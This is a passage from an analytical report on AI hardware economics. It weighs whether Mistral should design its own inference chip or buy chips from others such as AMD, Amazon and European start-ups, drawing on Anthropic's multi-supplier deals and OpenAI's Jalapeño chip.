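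This applies to Mistral, because Large 4 uses about a twentieth of its weights for each token, close to R1's eighteenth. Mistral has enough GPUs to build clusters of 96, but it needs enough simultaneous customers to fill them. The many customers who run its models in their own data centres don't contribute to its batches. A custom chip with the same balance of memory and arithmetic would have the same problem.

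### The cost of a million tokens

An operator pays for a chip by the hour, whether it owns or rents it, so the cost of tokens depends on how many the chip produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time the chip spends serving customers at that speed. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* uses the same formula without this term, which amounts to assuming the chip is always busy.

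As an illustration of the formula, suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens per second and has a utilisation of 60%. It makes 2.16 million tokens an hour, at about $1.39 per million. Suppose also that capital (mainly the purchase price) makes up 70% of the hourly cost, or $2.10, and that a custom chip cuts this by 40%. Capital then costs $1.26 an hour and everything else still costs $0.90, for a total of $2.16. If the custom chip has the same speed and utilisation, a million tokens cost $1.00, a saving of 28%.

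That saving is easy to lose. The cost would return to $1.39 if the custom chip produced only 720 tokens per second, or if poor software or a lack of suitable work reduced its utilisation to 43%.

Recent figures for these inputs vary widely. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates what it costs to own and run Nvidia's GPUs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of H100 rents from mid-October. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports speeds for a large mixture-of-experts model when each user receives about 50 tokens per second.

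| Input | Illustration | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost to an owner | $3 | GB200 $1.84, GB300 $2.36, Rubin $3.57 (Ibarra and colleagues) |
| Hourly rent | – | H100 $2.74 in actual transactions, $3.53 median advertised price (EconoTimes) |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,000 | GB300: about 2,200 in April 2026, about 11,200 in June (PyTorch) |
| Capital's share of hourly cost | 70% | 95% for an H100 server, counting only purchase and electricity (Yuan and Long) |
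| Utilisation | 60% | Depends on the operator's customers |

Mistral's purchase suggests that 70% is a reasonable share for capital. Its loan for GB300s comes to about $60,000 per GPU, or $1.71 an hour over four years, which is 72% of the $2.36 in the table. The share would be smaller if the GPUs lasted longer.

An illustrative speed of 1,000 tokens per second is low for a well-run cluster. At $2.36 an hour and 60% utilisation, the GB300's speed in June gives a cost of about 10 cents per million tokens. Published costs also differ in which tokens they count. The $0.181 per million for Ironwood counts both input and output tokens, and eight of every nine tokens in that test were input. Dividing the whole cost by the output tokens alone gives $1.63 per million.

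A chip that costs less per hour can still produce more expensive tokens. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, a GB300 costs its owner $2.31 an hour and AMD's MI355X costs $1.50, but the GB300 serves the model 11% more cheaply because it produces about 1.7 times as many tokens.

### Where a custom chip saves money

The most obvious saving is the chip seller's profit. Nvidia charges much more for a GPU than it costs to make, and a company with its own design doesn't pay that margin. Ironwood's results suggest how much price matters. At 20 tokens per second for each user, it produced only about 5% more tokens than a B200, but 50% more per dollar. The 50% figure is based on what an outside customer pays, including Google's mark-up. At Google's own cost, which Ibarra and colleagues put at $1.03 per chip-hour, Ironwood produced 77% more tokens per dollar than the B200.

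Mistral could not expect to match Google's cost, because it would have to spread the fixed design cost over far fewer chips. Ma and Patterson also report that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. As memory takes up more of a chip's cost, it becomes harder to cut the total by 40% with a better processor.

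A custom chip can also cut costs by leaving out circuits that a GPU includes. Nvidia's GPUs schedule their work while they run and support many kinds of program, including scientific ones that need 64-bit arithmetic. A TPU has a simpler core, a 256 by 256 grid of multipliers that pass data from one to the next without returning it to memory at each step.

Yuan and Long want to go much further and remove most of the arithmetic hardware too, since decoding barely uses it. They recommend Skymizer's HTX-301, a chip that uses ordinary computer memory instead of HBM and is made with an old, cheap manufacturing process. A $28,000 server of these chips can run DeepSeek-R1 for two users at about 20 tokens per second each, for about $12 per million tokens. That could suit an office that must keep its data in the building. It would make little sense for Mistral's cloud, because $12 is 46 times what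 they calculate for the 96-GPU cluster.

Lower precision saves time as well as memory. Using 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones doubles the limit in the earlier example from 200 to 400 tokens per second. The model may lose some accuracy, and the chip needs circuits for the smaller format to get the full benefit in prefill. Nvidia is ahead of Google's current chip in supporting such formats, and Rubin adds one that takes up just over 3 bits per weight. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and the chip looks up the value as it multiplies.

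Another approach is to put more memory on the chip itself. On-chip memory, or SRAM, is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of space. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth, over 2,000 times that of a B200. Each Groq chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM. These designs give a single user very fast answers, but Yuan and Long calculate that just storing DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits would take about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers. They are a poor way to make ordinary tokens cheap, though they suit customers who will pay extra for speed.

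Google's next inference chip, TPU 8i, takes a more moderate approach. It keeps HBM but triples the on-chip memory to 384 megabytes, so more of the KV cache can stay close to the arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson suggest a different kind of memory, high-bandwidth flash, which would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to start a read, so it would suit the weights, which don't change during inference, but not the KV cache. High-bandwidth flash is still a research proposal, so Mistral could hardly plan a first chip around it.

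Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory, an operator can also use a different chip for each. A prefill chip can do without the most expensive memory, and a decode chip can do without much of the arithmetic. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes it as heavily favouring arithmetic over memory bandwidth. Google now makes TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In TPU 8i, it also cut the longest path between chips in a group of about a thousand from 16 steps to 7, which helps mixture-of-experts models because the chips running them exchange many small messages.

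Specialised chips are harder to manage, however. With GPUs, an operator can move machines from prefill to decode within the hour as demand changes. SemiAnalysis points out that with dedicated chips, the operator chooses the proportion of prefill to decode chips when it places the order, and may need months to change it. Mistral is still growing quickly and probably can't predict its mix of work well enough to choose confidently.

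The last saving comes from designing the model and the chip together. A language model's attention layer works on blocks of numbers whose width the model's designers choose. A width of 128 fills only half of a TPU's 256-wide grid of multipliers, and a width of 64 only a quarter, while the remaining multipliers process zeros. A developer that knows the chip in advance can choose widths that fit, as Google does with its Gemini models.

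Mistral designs its own models, so it could do the same. This is the best technical argument for a chip of its own rather than a generic inference chip. GPUs work well with many different widths, so a model that fitted Mistral's chip would still run on customers' own Nvidia hardware, though perhaps not as cheaply as one optimised for GPUs.

### What Nvidia and software can also deliver

Nvidia can match most of the technical savings. It already has low-precision arithmetic, has announced a prefill chip, and offers Groq's designs for customers who want very fast token generation. It also works with Mistral to fit models to Nvidia hardware, as it did with Large 3. But Nvidia can't offer a chip without its own margin, or one that leaves out everything Mistral doesn't use. A custom chip's lasting savings would therefore have to come mainly from a lower purchase price and a simpler design.

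A custom chip also has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it arrives. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with the GB200, using tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack. Rubin costs almost twice as much per hour, but its cost per token was about 33% lower at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about 67% lower at 200. Even the smaller saving is more than the 28% from the illustrative custom chip. Mistral will get much of this saving from the Rubin GPUs it is already adding, without designing a chip.

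Those tests used DeepSeek-R1, which few people still run. Rubin's larger and faster memory should help more with today's bigger models, so its advantage over older GPUs may well increase.

Software has recently saved far more than either. PyTorch's reported increase from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second took two months, on the same model and type of GPU. At $2.36 an hour and 60% utilisation, it cuts the cost of a million tokens from about 50 cents to 10. Part of the gain came from multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model itself proposes several tokens at once. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that in another test on GB300s, this technique alone cut the cost per million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11.

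The biggest gains come soon after a model's release, when the software is still immature, but established models improve too. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that, over 30 to 60 days, the cost of serving Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, on B200s fell by 38% in a simple test and by 44% in one that imitates long coding sessions.

Better software can also improve a custom chip's performance. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours tuning Qwen3.5 for Ironwood, and Ibarra and colleagues expect further improvements from speculative decoding and from running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. In a comparison where only Nvidia's largest systems separated the two phases, they delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. Many companies help write software for Nvidia's GPUs, but Mistral would have to pay for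 nearly all the work on its own chip. If its engineers fell a few months behind, Mistral could lose all the savings from cheaper hardware.

This also makes benchmarks hard to use as evidence for or against a particular chip. AMD complains in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that Nvidia's published comparison used 4-bit numbers and aggressive multi-token prediction, which both favour Nvidia. With 8-bit numbers and no multi-token prediction, AMD's chip is cheaper at high speeds. Both results can be correct, so Mistral would need to test its own models, at the precision and speed its customers want, to know what a custom chip would save.

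### Models may change before the chip is ready

The main technical risk is that models can change a good deal in the years it takes to design and build a chip. Cerebras and Groq designed their chips about a decade ago, when a model could plausibly fit in on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew it, and both companies later had to add external memory.

Mistral's models are growing too. Large 3 has 675 billion weights and Large 4 has about a trillion, so a system with just enough memory for Large 3 would hold only about two-thirds of Large 4 at the same precision.

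Changes in model design can also make an expensive chip feature unnecessary. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much KV cache. A designer who had added a lot of memory to handle long conversations on V3.2 would have paid for capacity that V4-Pro doesn't need. Qwen3.5 replaces many of its attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Google's engineers had to write new routines to run these layers efficiently on Ironwood. They could do this because the TPU is still fairly programmable.

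A more radical change would be for text models to move to diffusion, which many image generators already use. A diffusion model produces a rough version of the whole output at once and improves it over several passes, rather than writing one token after another. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend that increases the need for arithmetic but not for memory. If text models made that move, a chip with little arithmetic capacity and a lot of memory bandwidth, which is ideal for decode today, would suit them poorly.

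A designer can reduce the risk by making the chip more programmable and giving it spare memory and arithmetic capacity, but each change makes the chip more like a GPU and reduces the saving. Mistral could also keep its future models close to what the chip does well, but it would then have to pass up some improvements that its competitors could adopt. It has also promised to serve other developers' open models, whose design it does not control.

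## Using chips that other companies design

Mistral can let other companies take the risk of predicting which chips will suit its models in several years, then buy whichever chip turns out to run them well. Mensch said this was already happening, with outside designers doing much of the work. He explained in *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* that Mistral's part is to build serving software that runs on "a multitude of chips", which he expected to lower the total cost of ownership (all the costs of running an accelerator over its life).

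Mensch did not name any of these designers. Neither did Lacroix in June, when Gerut reported him as saying that Europe had no equivalent of the American chips and that Mistral would help anyone who built one. Most of Mistral's models are open-weight, so a chip designer can download and adapt one without asking Mistral. A start-up's demonstration with a Mistral model therefore doesn't show that the two companies work together.

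### Moving a model to a new chip

A model written in PyTorch is a list of operations on tables of numbers. The new chip's compiler translates these operations into instructions for the chip and sets their order. It also selects which intermediate results to keep in on-chip memory and merges some neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't write a result to memory and immediately read it back. Compilers for custom chips often need the size of every table in advance, but customers' requests vary in length. Engineers therefore compile the model for several standard lengths and pad shorter requests with blanks, which wastes some arithmetic.

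Engineers also have to rewrite the kernels, the special routines that handle the most demanding steps. An attention kernel, for example, reads the KV cache in blocks. The best block size depends on the amount of on-chip memory and how fast data reaches it, so a good Nvidia kernel can perform poorly on a TPU if it is translated line by line. Someone who knows the new chip has to redesign the kernel.

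Chips also support different number formats, which adds work. Nvidia's NVFP4, the 4-bit format in which Mistral published Large 3, uses one scaling factor for every 16 weights. AMD's recent GPUs support a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, which uses a coarser scaling factor for every 32. To convert the model, engineers have to start from a more precise version, round the weights again and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Ironwood lacks 4-bit circuits, so engineers have to use 8-bit weights, which take twice as long to read, or unpack 4-bit weights as they arrive, which takes extra steps.

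A model as large as Large 4 also has to run on many chips, and the best way to divide it depends on the links between them. In an Nvidia rack, switches let each of the 72 GPUs send data directly to any other. An Ironwood chip has links to six neighbours, and data for a more distant chip has to pass through others. If engineers spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over Ironwood chips in the way that suits an Nvidia rack, they may overload those links.

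Finally, the engineers have to check that the model still gives the right answers. They can't just compare the texts it writes on each chip, because two chips that work correctly can produce different texts. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders. If two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the text.

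Engineers instead give both chips the same text and compare the probabilities each chip computes for the next token. If these differ too much, the engineers go through the model layer by layer to find where the difference begins. They also run the usual tests of coding, mathematics and long documents, and then send a small share of real requests to the new chip. Reinforcement learning needs particular care because the model learns from answers it has generated itself, often on different machines from those that update its weights, and numerical differences between the two can disturb the learning.

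### How a port fails

A failure is obvious when the compiler rejects an operation, the program crashes, or the chip runs so slowly that its tokens cost more than those from an Nvidia chip. It is more dangerous when a model runs at full speed but is slightly wrong, because its answers still look plausible.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had two such failures on Google's TPUs in August 2025 and described them in a postmortem that September. On 25 August it introduced a faulty setting on some TPU servers, after which Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

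The other failure came from the compiler. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits because the TPU handles those more naturally. Two parts of the program could then compute different tokens as the most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely one from consideration. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's standard tests had not caught the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic fixed the bug by switching to an exact but slightly less efficient method of choosing tokens.

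Anthropic had been using TPUs for years by then and had Google's help. Mistral would have to expect similar problems on a start-up's chip, whose compiler far fewer people have tested.

### Time and cost

If the chip's maker already supports similar models, engineers may need only days to get a new model running. Making it cheap to run takes weeks or months, as Google's hundreds of hours of work on Qwen3.5 suggest. Coding agents can help write kernels faster, but engineers still have to run long tests on the hardware. They also have to repeat some of the work for each new model, especially if its designers have changed the attention layers or the experts.

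If Mistral employed 20 engineers for this at $400,000 each a year, including overheads and test machines, the team would cost $8 million a year. If the new chip cut the cost of serving by 20%, close to Ironwood's 19% advantage over the B200, the team would pay for itself once it moved work that would have cost $40 million a year on Nvidia hardware. At $2.36 an hour, a GB300 costs about $20,700 a year, so $40 million covers about 1,900 GPUs, which draw about 3.5 megawatts. Mistral's inference site at Les Ulis has 10 megawatts.

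On these assumptions, Mistral already seems big enough to port its models to a second type of chip. It would not want to support five, because each additional type needs its own kernels, tests and spare parts. Each also splits the servers into separate groups that need their own spare capacity for busy hours.

### Anthropic on TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic has made more use of other companies' custom chips than any other leading developer. It trains and serves Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* puts the deal at tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. Anthropic called Amazon its main training partner.

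In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and had agreed with Amazon on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was due to be running by the end of 2026, over 20 times the power of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The agreement also covers Trainium4, with an option on later generations (Tarre, *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal*, 2026). Anthropic also agreed with Google and its design partner Broadcom on 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In July it added AMD as a supplier of up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026).

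Anthropic disclosed many of the terms in its filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts in the 2 November version, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the conditions in the first version, from a week earlier.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
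| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX (Nvidia GPUs) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
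| Google and others (more TPUs) | Estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, excluding the last row. It would still owe some of this if it used less, but the total overstates what it must pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) links to the outlet's report that $213.8 billion is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions the parties have yet to meet.

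Anthropic says it has lower costs and depends less on any one supplier as a result. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that makes this possible, a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to the different chips. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed the TPU expansion to the price-performance that Anthropic's teams had seen over several years, but his company was selling the chips. Neither company has published how much cheaper Claude's tokens are on a TPU than on a GPU.

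Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, 55% of its revenue a year later, and 58% in the third quarter of 2026. Its accounts don't show whether custom chips contributed to the improvement since 2025. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes it to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to.

The clearer benefit is capacity. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by April 2026, and Anthropic admitted that this growth had strained its service at peak hours. No single supplier could easily have provided enough chips, and Anthropic remained short even with all of its suppliers. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37%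 of those using ChatGPT.

In return, Anthropic became heavily dependent on Google and Amazon. The two minimum commitments total $231.3 billion, or about $27.5 billion a year if spread evenly, and Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If a better chip appears in 2029, Anthropic can buy it but must still pay for what it ordered from Google and Amazon. The SpaceX agreements, which use Nvidia GPUs, are much easier to end. This difference comes from the contracts, not the chips, but it shows that replacing Nvidia's hardware does not by itself make a developer less dependent on its suppliers.

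Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, own shares in it, lend to it and use its models. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in further financing as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity from Amazon. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each company can waive its cap.

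Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases computing equipment in data centres outside its rivals' clouds. It expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom is ready to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic will therefore depend less on its competitors but more on Broadcom, a chip company that is also its lender.

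Mistral can copy Anthropic's software strategy, but it lacks Anthropic's bargaining position. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic and wanted a famous customer for their chips, so they had strong reasons to help. Anthropic could also spread the cost of its engineers over a computing bill of $9.9 billion in one quarter, and it uses the chips for much more than serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If Mistral's split were similar, a 20% cut in the cost of serving customers would lower its whole computing bill by less than 7%. To save more, it would have to move research and training to the new chips too, which is harder.

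### Mistral's experience with Cerebras

Mistral has run a product on another company's custom chips at least once. In February 2025 it introduced Flash Answers in Le Chat, its chatbot, using wafer-sized processors from the American company Cerebras. The feature ran Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, at more than 1,100 tokens per second for text questions, fast enough to produce a page-long answer in about a second.

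This was far beyond what a GPU could do for one user at the time. Large 2 is not a mixture of experts, so the hardware has to read all 123 billion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, memory bandwidth would limit a B200, a newer GPU than most companies then had, to 65 tokens per second, and eight B200s to 520. Cerebras keeps the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster. It also used speculative decoding that it had developed with Mistral's researchers, so Mistral helped with the port as well as supplying the model.

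Flash Answers showed that Mistral could serve a popular product without Nvidia's chips, but not that doing so was cheaper. Speed was the selling point, and neither Mistral nor Cerebras published a cost per token. The approach has also become harder as Mistral's models have grown. At one byte per weight, Large 2 fits on three Cerebras wafers, which hold 44 gigabytes each. Large 4 needs at least 23 wafers for its weights alone, without any KV cache. Its mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce that number, because all the experts have to be in memory.

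Mistral appears to have published no results for a custom chip since then. Mensch's remark about "testing a few things here and there" came almost sixteen months after Flash Answers, and he gave no speeds, costs or dates.

### Chips Mistral could buy

AMD's GPUs are the easiest alternative. They exist in large numbers, PyTorch and vLLM support them, and AMD's programming tools are similar enough to CUDA that engineers can convert much of the code automatically. The GPUs are programmable, so Mistral could also rent them to customers who bring their own software. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and eight of them can hold Large 4 at 8 bits per weight with more than half the memory left for KV caches. It's less certain that Mistral would save money, since tokens from the MI355X cost slightly more than tokens from the GB300 in SemiAnalysis' test of MiniMax's models. Anthropic's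 order suggests that AMD's GPUs are good enough for a leading developer, at least when Nvidia can't supply all the chips it needs.

Amazon's Trainium3 may become the most interesting option. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that it now delivers more performance per dollar than the GB300 in SemiAnalysis' public tests. Until now, customers could only rent Trainium in Amazon's own cloud, which would have been awkward for Mistral because it sells independence from American clouds. But Amazon plans to sell the chips to other data centre operators in 2027. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) says sales would start late that year, but gives no customer or price. Without a price, Mistral can't know how much of the advantage Amazon would pass on. The timing would suit Mistral, since most of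 the gigawatt of capacity it wants by 2030 will still be unbuilt.

Amazon also released its own open model, Ergo, in December 2026. It is close to Large 4 in size, with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. If Amazon writes fast Trainium kernels for Ergo, Mistral may be able to reuse some of them. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design very conservative, so its kernels would help less with any unusual features of Large 4.

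Specialised inference companies offer less than they did in 2025. Cerebras has working chips and large customers, but its strength is speed for a single user. Groq had a similar strength, but in December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder, so buying a Groq design now means dealing with Nvidia. Amazon is entering the same niche with Trainium3SR, which uses on-chip memory to decode quickly. Lacroix's "great chip for transformers" sounds more like Sohu, a transformer-only chip that the American start-up Etched announced in 2024. Such a chip could be very efficient, but it would be the option most at risk if model designs changed.

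In Europe, three companies illustrate how far the choice still lags behind the American one.

Axelera, from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, has sold the most hardware. By February 2026 it had shipped to its 500th customer. Its best-known chip, Metis, runs AI in cameras, robots and drones, and is far too small for Large 4. Dina (2026) reports in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* that Axelera released a newer processor, Europa, for generative AI and agents in September 2026. Axelera is still developing Titania, its product for data centres and supercomputers, partly with an EU grant. Its customers and revenue are therefore weak evidence of whether it can build the chip Mistral needs.

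The French company VSORA has a chip, Jotunn8, with specifications much closer to that need. VSORA designed it for inference in data centres, with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, as much as the MI355X. The company raised $46 million in 2025 to bring the chip to production. That is little money for a competitor to Nvidia, since VSORA has to pay for software and customer support as well as the chip. Mistral would need to see Jotunn8 run a model of Large 4's size across many chips, because it can't judge the compiler or the links between chips from the specification of a single chip.

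Euclyd, also from Eindhoven, presented a more radical design in September 2025. Its Craftwerk processor would combine thousands of small computing units with a new kind of memory that Euclyd says is far faster than HBM. Its announced performance figures were projections for a future product. If Craftwerk achieves them, it would suit large models very well, but Mistral can't plan a data centre around it yet.

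Of these companies, only AMD sells hardware that Mistral could install in its own buildings today at a scale of tens of megawatts and use for most of its work. That may change within a year or two, and Mistral loses little by testing the others in the meantime.

### Buying or designing

A company can get most of the saving from custom chips by using ones that another company designs. In the comparison of Ironwood with the B200 at 20 tokens per second for each user, tokens on Ironwood were about 44% cheaper for Google and about 33% cheaper for an outside customer. The customer therefore kept roughly three-quarters of the saving after paying Google's mark-up. Mistral's own chip would have to beat that 33% while spreading its fixed design cost over a small number of units.

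Buying a chip is also faster than designing one, and easier to reverse. Mistral can test a finished chip within months and reject it if the results are poor, losing only its engineers' time. A company that designs a chip has to spend most of the money before the chip can run any real requests. But buying a lot of unusual hardware carries a risk. Anthropic mostly rents its chips, but Mistral owns those at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and if it couldn't repay its loans, a bank would find a start-up's accelerators harder to resell than Nvidia's GPUs. Mistral might prefer to lease, or ask the chip company to share the risk.

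A working port can also help Mistral negotiate with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems because it could credibly switch to TPUs, even though it had not yet used one. Mistral could expect a smaller discount, because OpenAI orders gigawatts and, while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell Mistral's share to someone else. But Mistral can credibly threaten to switch as soon as its models run well on an AMD GPU or a Trainium. If Mistral designed its own chip instead, Nvidia would have years to respond before it was finished.

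Mistral gives up control when it uses another company's chips. The supplier decides which number formats to support, how much memory to add, whom to serve first in a shortage and whether to make another generation. TSMC also makes Amazon's Trainium3, and Voltgrid News reports that the foundry's limited capacity is the main constraint on Amazon's sales, so a second supplier may run short at the same time as the first. A start-up might treat Mistral as its most important customer but then run out of money or sell itself to Nvidia, leaving Mistral with kernels for a chip that has no successor.

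Mistral could recover some influence over chip design by becoming an early customer of a young chip company. Such a company has good reason to ask what Mistral's next models will look like before it settles its design, so Mistral could shape both the model and the chip without employing the chip's engineers. The help that Lacroix offered European companies might lead to such an arrangement. Mistral would have to reveal its plans to the supplier well in advance, and probably promise an order before anyone had seen the chip work.

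## The steps and costs of designing a chip, with OpenAI as the example

A company that wants full control over its chip has to design one, usually with a specialist's help. OpenAI is the closest precedent for Mistral because it also began as a model developer without a chip business. In October 2025, it announced that it would design accelerators and deploy 10 gigawatts of them with Broadcom, an American chip company (OpenAI, 2025). Broadcom was to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The companies had signed only a term sheet for the deployment, which is a preliminary outline of a contract.

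The chip was almost finished by then. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the team's first hiring to the middle of 2024 and the tape-out, when the finished design went to the foundry, to November 2025, about 16 months later. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip as Jalapeño in June 2026, it said the work from initial design to tape-out took nine months. Both figures can be right if OpenAI spent about the first seven months hiring people and deciding what to build. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI describes the nine months as running "from design to production", which is wrong, because in June it had only engineering samples in its laboratory.

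Companies seldom publish a schedule for each step, so the usual times below are rough, and several of the steps overlap.

| Step | Rough usual time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Workload and architecture | 6–12 months | From mid-2024 |
| Logic design and verification | 12–18 months | Nine months up to tape-out, including physical design |
| Physical design | 6–12 months | Finished in November 2025 |
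| Making and packaging the first chips | 4–6 months | About six months, to May 2026 |
| Testing, corrections and qualification | 9–15 months | Still under way in August 2026 |
| Volume production and deployment | 6–12 months | Planned for 2027 |

### Choosing the workload and the architecture

Engineers begin by recording how long the requests to the company's models and the answers are, how many users share a batch, and how quickly each answer has to arrive. They then write a program that estimates how fast a proposed chip would do this work, and use it to compare many variants, such as chips with more memory or fewer arithmetic units. A few dozen people can do this, so it is cheap compared with the later steps. But a mistake here does the most harm, because a chip can work as designed and still suit the wrong models, and nobody can change its balance of memory and arithmetic once the foundry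 has made it.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño only for inference, but made it flexible enough to handle different models and workloads. Shan and colleagues saw it run three open models in OpenAI's laboratory, and they reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also chose to use one chip for both prefill and decode, so that it wouldn't have to predict how much of each it would need. Jalapeño has a grid of multipliers like the TPU's, but it can work on smaller blocks of numbers, so it wastes less arithmetic when a model's dimensions don't match the grid.

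OpenAI's most unusual choice was to divide the chip's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM. A core can fetch data from its own slice quickly and with a predictable delay, but the software has to put every weight and every part of the KV cache in the right place. OpenAI also chose HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, which gives the chip 216 gigabytes of memory and 15.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, nearly twice the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200.

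OpenAI could base these choices on records of one of the world's busiest AI services. Mistral has fewer users to learn from and has promised to serve other developers' models as well as its own, so a flexible design would make even more sense for it.

### Writing and checking the logic

In logic design, engineers write code that describes what each part of the chip does at every tick of its clock, and software translates the code into logic gates. They design the chip's distinctive parts, such as the multiplier grid, and usually license standard parts, such as memory controllers and high-speed links. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself, with some help from Broadcom.

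Other engineers check that the code does what the architects intended. This step, called verification, often needs more people than the design. They can't test every case, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Instead, they simulate a large selection of cases and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a small block can never break a given rule.

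Simulation is slow. Suppose a simulation of the whole chip runs 1,000 clock cycles per second. Jalapeño runs 1.7 billion per second, so simulating one second of its work would take about 20 days. An emulator, a large machine that imitates the design in reprogrammable chips, might run a million cycles per second and get through the same second of work in about half an hour. Emulators cost millions of dollars, and engineers still can't run more than a few minutes of real work on them before tape-out.

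The bugs that remain tend to involve rare coincidences, such as two cores writing to the same memory location just as a link fails. If software can avoid the situation, the workaround slows the chip a little. If not, the company has to correct the design and make the chip again.

### Physical design and tape-out

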